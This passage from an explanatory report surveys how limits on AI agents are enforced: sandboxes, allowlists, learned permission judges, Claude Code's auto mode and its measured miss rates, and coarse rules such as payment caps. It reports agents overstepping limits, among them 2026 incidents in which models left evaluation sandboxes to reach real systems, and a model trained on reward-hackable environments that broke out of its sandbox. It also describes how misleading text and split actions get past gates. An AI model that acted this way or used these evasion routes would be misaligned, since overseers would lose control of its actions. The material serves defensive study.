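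GitLab, a platform for software development, uses the same Anthropic tool to sandbox agents. A project can extend the network rules through a settings file, but GitLab reads this file only from the project's main branch, so an agent's edit on a working branch has no effect until it reaches the main branch. If a person must approve changes to the main branch, the agent cannot loosen its own limits unnoticed.

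An enforcer also has to be running to limit an agent. In the May 2026 version of Claude Code, if the sandbox could not start, the agent displayed a warning and ran commands without it, unless the user had configured this to be an error. GitLab's agents do the same by default, but the warning appears only in a log. Since version 19.6, GitLab's administrators can make such a job fail instead. GitLab says this setting is not a complete guarantee, because it depends on finding the sandboxing program in the job's environment, which some projects build themselves.

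### What does an allowlist entry grant?

A developer usually adds a host to an allowlist for one purpose, but the entry in effect permits everything the service will do for whoever calls it.

| Entry | What the developer wants | What the entry also permits |
|---|---|---|
| A code-hosting site such as github.com | Downloading a library | Uploading data to any account the caller can write to |
| The Docker service on the same machine | Building a container | Controlling the machine |
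| A payment service | Checking whether an invoice has been paid | Making any transfer that the caller's credentials allow |

Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com may let an agent leak data. It also warns that a connection to Docker effectively gives an agent access to the whole host machine, because Docker can start programs there with extensive rights. In both cases, the enforcer works as intended and the agent contacts only a permitted service.

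An allowed service may also have connections of its own. GitLab notes that if an agent takes over the service, the agent can use whatever the service can reach. For example, a company might allow an internal build server without considering that the server has open internet access. To find out what the agent can reach, the developer has to check the allowlist and trace the connections of every service on it.

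Services on the agent's own machine need particular care, because many accept any local request without a password. Codex's network rules block local connections by default. GitLab's sandbox always allows them, along with connections to the machine that hosts the agent's container.

A developer can narrow an allowlist entry by placing a proxy in front of the service to check what each request does. Anthropic's Git proxy, for example, limits the agent to one branch, whereas a plain entry for github.com would allow much more. OpenAI restricts web access for its employees' agents to pages from its own cache, so an agent can presumably read a page without sending anything to the site's owner.

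Limiting the credentials has a similar effect, because what a service will do depends on who is calling. If the payments assistant only checks invoices, a credential that cannot make transfers removes the danger in the table's last row. If the assistant also pays them, both the allowlist and the credential must permit transfers. A separate gate must then check the payee and the amount before the request leaves, because the sandbox cannot apply the daily cap.

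## What happens when a rule needs judgement?

Under the email assistant's rule on personal data, a program can check the recipient exactly, but no exact test can establish whether "Anna is off again, same reason as in March" reveals something about Anna's health. "Contains personal data" is a semantic predicate, a condition that depends on meaning. Only a fallible judge can evaluate it, usually a language model or a smaller trained classifier. The gate can still be deterministic and block every email the judge flags, but it can block or allow the wrong emails because the judge can be wrong.

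### Why no threshold removes the errors

Many judges return a score rather than a yes or no. Ray, for example, asked language models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely an action was to violate a rule. The gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold, which the developer has to choose.

Suppose a judge scores ten emails to unapproved recipients. The four with personal data score 90, 80, 60 and 30. The six without it score 70, 40, 20, 10, 10 and 5.

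| Threshold | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 50 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 25 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |

The scores of the two groups overlap, so lowering the threshold removes misses only by adding false blocks. A better judge would have less overlap, but the information it receives limits how far it can improve. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, to show that for any given information and tolerated miss rate there is a lowest achievable false-block rate. Combining several judges that work from the same information doesn't get below that rate. For example, the text of an email may not establish whether "12 Maple Street" is a shop or a customer's home, however good the judge is. Access to the customer database would settle it.

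*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* found the same trade-off in classifiers that choose which permissions an agent gets for a task. The 2026 paper compared RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the purpose, with Claude Haiku, which got only a few examples. RoBERTa-large was more cautious about granting permissions, but in 21% of tasks it withheld at least one the agent needed, compared with 11% for Haiku.

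False blocks also tend to outnumber correct ones when violations are rare. If 10 in 10,000 emails contain personal data, a judge that misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails will block 9 of the 10 emails with personal data and about 100 harmless ones. Anyone who reviews those blocks will soon expect them to be false alarms.

### How misses add up

An agent that runs for a long time gives the judge many chances to be wrong. If the judge misses each violating step with probability β, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in H violating steps is

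1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

If the judge misses 1% of violations (β = 1%) and the agent proposes a violation at each of 100 steps (H = 100), the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing that to 5% would require a judge that misses only about one violation in 2,000. Most agents propose far fewer violations. If only one step in ten is a violation, the chance of a miss over 100 steps is about 10% with the original judge.

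The formula is valid only if the judge's misses are independent, which is doubtful in practice. A judge that misses a health reference in one email will probably miss it in the next, so misses may cluster. An agent that rewords a blocked email until it passes is more likely to succeed than the formula suggests, because it adjusts each attempt in light of the last.

### Ray's test of 23 judges

Ray gave 23 judges the same 132 items from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. He measured how well each judge told the two groups apart by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attacker's goal a higher score than a randomly chosen user request, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. Larger models were not consistently better, and none was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open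 model with an AUC of 0.813.

He then tried to choose thresholds that would keep the expected miss rate below a target. The method, conformal calibration, ranks the scores of a sample of n known violations from lowest to highest and sets the threshold to the score at position (n + 1) × target, rounded down. It makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it requires future violations to resemble the sample.

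At a target of 5%, the gate blocked everything for all 23 judges because the calibration sample was too small. The method needs at least 19 violations for calibration to set a threshold at that target, and Ray used only half of the 35 available, keeping the rest for testing. The result is therefore not evidence that the judges couldn't have met the target with more data.

The 10% target is more informative. Its threshold was the lowest score of any violation in the sample, so a single harmless-looking violation could lower it. With Gemma-2-9B, the gate missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant items. At the 20% target, the measured miss rate was 13.8%, but the margin of error reached 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that the gate met the target.

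These figures are weak evidence of how the judges would perform in a real agent, because the test items were instructions, not tool calls. An instruction to send money may be proper or an attack, depending on who gave it, and the judges weren't told who did. Ray tested this missing context separately, with 123 pairs in which the call and the text were identical and only the source of the instruction changed, from the user to an untrusted document. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs. One with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and scored the rest equally, and one with half a billion never distinguished the two versions. On 60 hand-made tool calls, the same 7-billion-parameter judge came close to what a developer would want at the 10% target, with 6.4% misses and 3% false blocks.

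*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) builds a benchmark from matched cases like these. The request, rule and effect stay the same while the evidence of authorisation changes, so a judge that always approves or always rejects fails half the cases.

Calibration also fails if someone tries to mislead the judge, because the violations no longer resemble the sample. When Ray added one short misleading text to what the judges read and kept the threshold fixed, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges he tested this way. He concludes that "*naive* calibration is not a security boundary". A developer could allow for such attacks by aiming for a lower miss rate, but would first have to establish how much the worst possible text could raise it.

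### Asking a person instead

A gate can also refer the question to the user, who knows what the request meant. The weakness is approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for approval. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different one.

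In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that stands in for the user is a language model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

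The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Both allowed the remaining 110. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The artificial setting probably made the people look worse. They worked in an environment built for the study, so a mistake could not destroy anything of theirs, and they knew that somebody was evaluating them but not on what. The commands were clearly dangerous, which also made them the easiest kind for a classifier to catch. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands either side blocked, and it had an interest in the result. Even so, a difference of 800 to 6 is hard to explain by the setting alone.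 The experiment is good evidence against relying on prompts that people click through all day, but it does not show how auto mode compares with an engineer who carefully checks one change to a production database.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their mode, and those who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work.

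### How auto mode decides

Auto mode allows some actions without classifier review, including reading files and editing files inside the project folder. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning.

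Error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026 show the trade-off between misses and false blocks in a real product. Adding the second stage to the first cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The 17% is the most realistic of these miss rates but also the least certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could easily be between about 9% and 30%.

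In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, but the classifier treated the request as permission to do so.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving something. It removes the tool results because injected instructions usually arrive in them. Adding both back made the classifier miss more actions that went too far. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

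When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person. This limits how many dangerous actions can get through. If an agent proposed only dangerous actions, and each had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would almost certainly get through eventually without a limit. Stopping after three blocks in a row reduces that chance to about 43%.

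Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version of Claude Code starts terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan.

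Anthropic had strengthened the classifier before the August change, using synthetic attacks supplied by Apollo Research, a safety company. Apollo then tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a further test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models with no permission checks.

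### An independent test with a much higher miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 requests whose wording left some doubt about what the agent was allowed to change. The requests were to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. A user might, for example, ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other jobs have similar names. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected something outside the permitted set. Auto mode let 115 of these 142 through, a miss rate of 81%.

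| Test of auto mode | Violating actions | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions that went too far | 52 | 17% | 0.4%, on ordinary traffic |
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

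Part of the difference comes from actions the classifier never reviewed. The test kept the records of jobs and stored files inside the project folder, where auto mode allows edits without review. The agent made 93 of its changes by editing files there, and all 51 violations among them went through. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can check them in the project's version history, which works well for source code but not for a file that controls a running system. Removing stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses.

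But the classifier also missed 70% of the violations that it did review, mainly because the test was built from the cases it handles worst. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, and an employee had refused each one or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person had already found something wrong with it. Ji and colleagues instead placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A command that cancels a colleague's job looks the same as one that cancels the user's own. The classifier can't tell them apart without information about who owns each job, which is usually in the tool results that Anthropic removes. Anthropic had warned at launch that auto mode might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

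Ji and colleagues say that their rate neither contradicts the 17% nor applies to everyday use. They tested one model, once per request, with simulated tools. Another language model labelled the actions, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of 50 actions. The agent edited so many files partly because it couldn't find the tools it expected, which might happen less often on a well-configured machine. The result still shows that auto mode's miss rate depends on the work. A team whose agents mostly write code can expect a miss rate closer to Anthropic's figures than a team whose agents tidy up shared servers can.

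The same trade-off appeared when a request concerned production systems or other shared resources. Misses fell from 88% to 75%, but false blocks rose from 9% to 35%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% without permission checks. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a study by Serdar and Mertayak in which models acting as judges wrongly held back authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

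Better evidence could reduce both errors. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a judge that receives a short report of what a command changes when it runs in a sandbox. In one case, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, and the report showed that the tool also overwrote a source file. In another, a database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes because the command had deleted three tables. Both commands were exactly what the user had asked for, and a version of auto mode with a substituted classifier model had allowed them. The method can't help with an email, because its effects on the recipient happen outside the sandbox. A report that quotes changed files may also bring back some of the untrusted text that Anthropic deliberately removes.

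### Does a learned judge count as hard enforcement?

It arguably does. The agent can ignore a rule in its prompt but not a block by the judge, and Ray's enforceability theorem covers such gates as long as the judge's answers are correct. Exact rules are fallible too, because somebody has to translate the prohibition into code and can get it wrong. A program that searches emails for the word "diagnosis" would give the same verdict every time and still miss the sentence about Anna.

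At a miss rate of 17%, a learned judge lets about one violation in six take effect, which is soft enforcement in Baracaldo's terms. The judge is also too large to analyse completely, as Anderson requires. The maker can replace the model behind it at any time, which changes the rule in practice even though nobody has rewritten it. Misleading text can also change its verdicts, as Li and colleagues suspected and as Ray found for most of the judges he tested this way.

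Both sides are right, but about different rules. If the gate is always in the path, "no action that the judge flags takes effect" is a hard constraint, but "no personal data reaches an unapproved recipient" is not, because the judge may fail to flag a violation. Product names can hide this difference. Auto mode now has "hard deny" rules for actions such as sending secrets outside the company, which the classifier is designed never to approve, even if the user asks. These rules remove the exception for user consent, which caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action sends secrets outside. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

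A developer who needs a guarantee about personal data can use a stricter exact rule, much like Schneider's ban on sending after reading a file. The email assistant's gate could refuse every message to an unapproved recipient once the assistant has opened a customer record or the user's mailbox. If those are the only places where the assistant can find personal data, the rule needs no judge. The judge can then review the remaining messages, such as those where the user typed a customer's details into the request. It may miss some leaks, but the exact rule will already have stopped the largest ones.

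## Why do coarse constraints leave the forbidden outcome reachable?

A company that cannot define a harmful payment exactly can still limit the size of each transfer, because any program can compare two numbers. But the amount is only a proxy for harm. Most large payments are legitimate and some small ones are not, so the limit is a coarse constraint that will block some harmless transfers and permit some harmful ones. Even if the gate applies the limit without error, the agent can still use permitted actions to reach the outcome the company wanted to prevent.

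### Five transfers of 90 euros

Suppose the assistant may transfer at most 100 euros at a time. It can still send 450 euros to one payee in five transfers of 90 euros. A daily cap of 100 euros per payee stops this after the first transfer, but the assistant can still send 90 euros to each of five payees. A daily cap of 250 euros across all payments stops both sequences after the second transfer.

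| Rule | Paid out in five attempts, one payee | Paid out in five attempts, five payees | Most that can leave in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100 per transfer | 450 | 450 | No limit |
| At most 100 per payee per day | 90 | 450 | 100 for each payee |
| At most 250 per day in total | 180 | 180 | 250 |

If a rule limits the total transferred, an agent can't get around it by splitting a payment. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a test in which an agent was told to move 600 in a day, splitting the transfer if necessary, despite a limit of 500. After a transfer of 350, the gate refused another of 300, which would have brought the total to 650.

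But each refinement makes the rule harder to enforce. To enforce the limit per transfer, the gate needs only the amount. For the cap per payee, it also needs running totals and a reliable way to identify payees. If one supplier has two accounts under different names, the gate keeps two totals and the supplier can receive 180 euros. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Policy Violations* that keeping more history does not help if the gate assigns payments to the wrong entity. The accounts' shared ownership may not appear in either the call or the trace. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* proposes supplying such facts from a model of the organisation's people, resources and the relations between them, which somebody has to keep up to date.

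The global cap needs a single total of all payments from the account, including those still in progress. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, reserves the amount of each approved payment and releases it only if nobody signs the transaction. A signed but unsent transaction still counts toward the total, because the agent could send it later. This prevents overspending, but payments that never happen can use up the allowance.

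The larger drawback of the global cap is that it blocks legitimate work. If five suppliers each send a genuine invoice for 90 euros, the assistant can pay only two of them that day. Raising the cap to 450 euros lets all five payments through, but it also lets through five wrongful payments of the same size. No limit on amounts can distinguish the genuine payments from the wrongful ones, because the amounts and the number of payees are identical. The gate has to check something that differs between them, such as whether each invoice matches an order that an employee placed.

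A rule that requires a matching order is much closer to what the company wants. However, employees then have to record every order, and the gate will block an urgent payment to a plumber someone hired by phone. The order is also still only a proxy, since the goods may never have arrived.

### Why the agent needs no intent to evade

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice for 450 euros, and the gate refuses because the limit is 100 euros per transfer. To finish the task, the assistant may well propose five transfers of 90 euros. An employee might know that the limit exists so that a manager approves larger payments, but the refusal does not include that reason. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber attributes unwanted actions to agents working towards completing their tasks without reliably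 understanding limits that a human employee would take for granted.

An agent can also reach the forbidden outcome without ever being refused. In an example from Kurady and colleagues, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day, but a gate checks only the per-purchase limit. The agent makes three $90 purchases of office supplies in a day, as it needs them, and exceeds the daily limit by $20.

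Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that if an agent searches for the best way to achieve a goal and its designers exclude one option, the agent moves to the best remaining option, which may be nearly the same as the excluded one. In Arbital's example, the designers of an AI that maximises human happiness penalise it for giving people heroin, and it turns to cocaine. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the substitute may be just as dangerous.

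According to Arbital, this is likely when the agent is searching for whatever meets some criterion, the domain has too many similar options for anyone to list, and the designers can't specify exactly which outcomes they want. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none serves the same purpose. A payment service with one transfer function is closer to tic-tac-toe, because a transfer has only a few fields and a developer can work out what each rule still allows. A command line is closer to the heroin example, because a program run there can do almost anything.

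Arbital recommends letting an AI choose only among options that its designers have approved, instead of excluding bad options one at a time. A commenter on the page objects that the problem is mostly an argument against one design, a system that maximises a goal subject to a list of improvised exceptions, and that sensible developers would not build it. The discussion concerns penalties inside the AI's own goal, not external gates, but a company that buys a capable agent and adds a list of forbidden commands has built something quite similar. The agent still searches among the remaining actions for one that completes the task.

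### Five kinds of gap

The omissions in coarse rules fall into five groups, and a different design principle narrows each of them.

| Gap | Example with payments | Principle that narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Another action has the same effect | A cap on the transfer tool does not cover standing orders | Write the rule on the effect and enforce it where all routes meet |
| A permitted service has wider powers | Access for paying a supplier also allows changes to the supplier's bank details | Grant only the operations that the task needs |
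| Permitted steps are harmful together | Five transfers of 90 euros | Check the whole trace, including where data came from |
| The effect occurs later or elsewhere | Transfers requested on different days leave the account on the same date | Check at the moment of the effect, and include the systems that act on the agent's output |
| The designer did not model a channel | The message line of a transfer carries personal data | Refuse by default and open only channels that somebody has examined |

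A cap on money leaving the account covers standing orders and any payment tool the company adds later. Similarly, a rule that documents must stay recoverable covers more than a ban on one deletion command. But the bank can enforce the cap only with the information it has, which may not include the invoice.

People often grant broader permissions than they intend because they have only one use in mind. Mint reports that in September 2026 Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer the reviewer's pickup address. The reviewer had chosen "Always" when granting the permission, but expected Muse to ask him about offers. Meta said that it had not violated any privacy controls and that it would make the prompt clearer. Separate permissions for answering questions and accepting offers would have brought what he granted closer to what he intended, but would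 have required more prompts.

Permissions can also add up. AESP approves a payment if any one of the agent's rules permits it, so a company cannot tighten the limits by adding a stricter rule. It has to change or remove the looser one. In FORGE, by contrast, a single denial blocks a call.

It is difficult to limit later effects if nobody knows their size in advance. According to *Agent Contracts* (2026), the cost of a call to a language model is known only after the call is complete, so a monitor can enforce a spending limit only approximately. For example, if an agent has spent 9.50 of its 10 euros and the next call costs 2 euros, the total reaches 11.50 euros. The gate could refuse any call whose maximum cost exceeds the remaining budget, but the agent would then often have to stop with money left.

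An agent's output can have effects outside its sandbox when other software uses it. For example, an agent in the Codex sandbox can leave harmful code for the user's editor to run. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* argues that the security boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on the agent's output. To extend the boundary this way, the developer has to find out which programs use the agent's files.

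Channels that nobody thought of are the hardest to close, because a developer cannot write a specific rule for them. Refusing by default closes even these, if the enforcer controls the layer they run through. For the message line, the gate could discard the assistant's text and insert the invoice number itself. This would prevent the assistant from sending personal data there, but also from adding a useful note to the supplier.

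### Combinations that no single check detects

Steps that are individually permitted but harmful together need the most elaborate repairs. Kurady and colleagues give the example of an insurer whose staff must review any application with more than $250,000 in losses over five years. A gate checks an application with $210,000 in losses and correctly lets it proceed without review. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, but nothing repeats the check, so the insurer automatically issues a quote even though losses now total $285,000. The gate applied the rule before the final figure was available, and the component that read the later document didn't have the rule. In this case, the insurer needs to run the existing check again just before it commits to the quote.

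Repeating the check does not help if earlier steps have changed the evidence. In another example, an application with at least three significant problems must go to a more senior person. One application starts with four, but three components, each acting within its authority, correct an address, remove an apparent duplicate and classify a discrepancy as minor. The gate then counts one problem and lets the application through. Kurady and colleagues propose that the gate recount from the original evidence. But if a component has deleted that evidence, no later check can recover it. If a language model judged the discrepancy to be minor, a similar model may repeat that judgement. Kurady and colleagues support their classification with constructed examples and do not test the detector they propose.

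*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a monitor detects combinations of actions that produce a forbidden outcome. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an external auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file and propose sending it. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a monitor can detect the problem only from the file's history.

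Their monitor records which sources went into each file and, like FORGE, treats every input as a possible contributor. This record alone is not enough to decide the auditor example, because the permitted totals also come from the invoice rows. The monitor must therefore also check how the agent derived the file. If the record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown", and in the experiment the gate blocked on that result.

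The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violating actions. Used as a gate, it reduced the share of cases in which one agent carried out a harmful action from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate tasks. Because it misses some violations, it does not guarantee that every harmful action is blocked.

Human approval did worse in a related study with 80 volunteers. Those who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing another group the user's original instruction and a full log reduced this to 32.5%, and showing a third group a display that connected the relevant steps reduced it to 24.2%. With 20 people per group, the difference between these last two groups could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each of these two groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

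### The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Several incidents in 2026 showed agents going beyond limits that their developers had intended.

- OpenAI meant to confine its models to a cybersecurity evaluation, but they gained access to systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a two-week pause in some training as its response.
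- Anthropic meant its models to attack only fictional targets in evaluations, but they gained unauthorised access to real systems, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company added several layers of defence, including a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment.
- The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, but the model took actions there that nobody had authorised, and Anthropic now plans to examine with evaluators whether they can reliably stop such runs.
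- OpenAI did not authorise a model that was researching public statistics to enter non-public parts of an Australian government service, but it did so, and OpenAI introduced stronger isolation, restricted internet access and more monitoring for similar evaluations, according to Mint.
- OpenAI meant to keep an agent in training away from outside services, but on 20 September the agent reached one, and Mediafax reports that OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking and will not resume training that model.

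Not all of these incidents had the same cause. In the evaluations that Anthropic reported in July, somebody had left internet access open by mistake, so the intended limit was not in force. The British test allowed general internet access, a coarse permission that covers far more than any one task needs. The September incident at OpenAI involved a channel that the existing restrictions did not fully cover. A second independent layer is a sensible response to all of these, because a mistake in one layer would no longer be enough to allow the forbidden outcome.

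### Are tighter limits enough?

People disagree about whether the main lesson is to restrict agents more tightly or to change how the models behave. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argues for tighter restrictions. It says that the models pursued the goals they had been given, without malice, in environments that were less reliable than expected, so organisations should focus on what a model can reach, what permissions it has and how software enforces them. This argument is strong because a model can affect the world only through the systems connected to it. If the bank itself refuses to pay out more than 250 euros a day, a more capable assistant still cannot make it pay 300 unless the assistant can alter the bank's software or records.

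In SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026), Emily Choi-Greene of ClearlyAI similarly recommends narrowing an agent's tasks and tools instead of relying on it to follow orders perfectly. At the same conferences, Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity argued that restricting privileges is not enough, because an agent's context and intent also matter.

One argument for working on the model's dispositions is that any useful set of permissions still allows some harm. A coding agent has to write code, and some code is harmful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds that persistent models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. After seeing new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused access, improved the model's alignment and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. More capable models can also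 find gaps that weaker ones would have missed, so a limit that worked last year may fail even if nobody has changed it.

Anthropic provides some experimental evidence that models with different dispositions can differ greatly in how hard they test the same limits. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other simulated systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. Another language model simulated the results of every tool call, so the experiment does not show how often such attacks would succeed.

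However, developers cannot yet measure those dispositions well enough to rely on them. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a misconfigured security exercise with no legitimate solution.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who had doubted that capable models would escape human control, now argue for both approaches. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports that they revised some of their assumptions because companies had implemented basic controls less well than the pair expected and agents had become better at exploiting weak environments. They still see little evidence that agents have persistent goals, and note that people were able to intervene.

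How much each approach can contribute depends on the agent's job. An assistant that pays invoices needs only a few operations, so a developer can tighten its limits until the worst permitted outcome is tolerable, whatever the model is inclined to do. An agent that maintains software or researches questions on the open internet couldn't work under limits that tight. Its developer has to allow actions that could do serious harm, and the model largely determines which of them the agent takes.

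## What does enforcement cost, and how is it tested?

A gate slows the agent down, sometimes blocks legitimate actions, and can make tasks fail. People also have to write and maintain its rules. These drawbacks vary independently. A gate that adds only a few milliseconds to each call can still make a third of the agent's tasks fail, and one that never blocks a legitimate action may have taken weeks to write. Task failures are the hardest to measure because they depend on what the agent does after a block.

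### Delay and labour

A gate that applies exact rules rarely adds enough delay to matter. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that intercepts tool calls in 14 agent frameworks. It collects all the text in a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks and leaks, and then applies the developer's rules. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, the gate added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay.

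If the gate uses a language model to judge a call, the user has to wait for that second model. Human review can take longer. AEGIS sends high-risk calls to a reviewer and suspends the agent for up to five minutes pending a decision.

*Soteria* reports that writing the rules took a few hours for each of three benchmarks, which needed 24, 33 and 41 rules. Its developers spent most of that time reading the written policies and checking rules that a model had drafted. *LEANGUARD* has 45 rules in 583 lines of code, covering a simulated shop, airline and telephone company. People reviewed and corrected this code.

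These figures leave out maintenance. Soteria's developers found some wrong and missing rules only when they audited their results. Reddy and colleagues warn that gates tuned for one model may block too much with another, so a company may have to audit its rules again when it changes models, even if its written policy stays the same. But Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *MENTOR* that a set of rules built once for a manual can serve every task the manual covers, so the labour is easiest to justify for procedures that a company repeats often.

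### What 48 blocked attacks can show

Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them. They derived the attacks from documented techniques and earlier benchmarks, and the gate's patterns cover mostly the same categories. The result therefore shows that the patterns work on the kinds of attack they were written for. Developers can rerun such a suite after every change to check that nothing has broken.

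The suite does not show what share of future attacks the gate would stop. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of those the gate will face, a gate that misses 6% of attacks would still block all 48 about one time in 20. Real attackers also do not choose their attacks at random, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS may miss variants it has no pattern for.

In a test of 500 harmless calls, AEGIS wrongly flagged six, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which also appears in a common attack. The false-block rate therefore depends heavily on the agent's job, since an agent that analyses sales data might run into this error every day, while one that never queries a database would avoid it. If each call independently had a 1.2% chance of being wrongly blocked, an agent that makes 100 calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one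 false block.

### What an agent does after a block

A blocked agent may correct the call, ask the user, give up, or keep proposing the same call. In one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' agent repeatedly received the same rejection and failed all five attempts. Anand and colleagues argue that this is likely when a gate only rejects calls, because the agent still has no information about which step would be acceptable.

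*LEANGUARD* compares different responses to a forbidden call. Five models of different sizes completed 72.7% of tasks without a gate and 68.9% with a gate that returned only a notice that the call had not been executed. When the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, they completed 70.9%, and the number of actions they recovered after a block rose from 34 to 48. However, the largest model completed fewer tasks with the rule and hint (71.2%) than with the bare refusal (75.9%). Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

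When a call is blocked, a program can also search for a permitted one itself. *LEANGUARD* describes a search that found an acceptable correction for 88 of 252 calls blocked because of their arguments, in a median of 2 milliseconds. The test used only recorded refusals, so it is unclear how many tasks these corrections would have saved.

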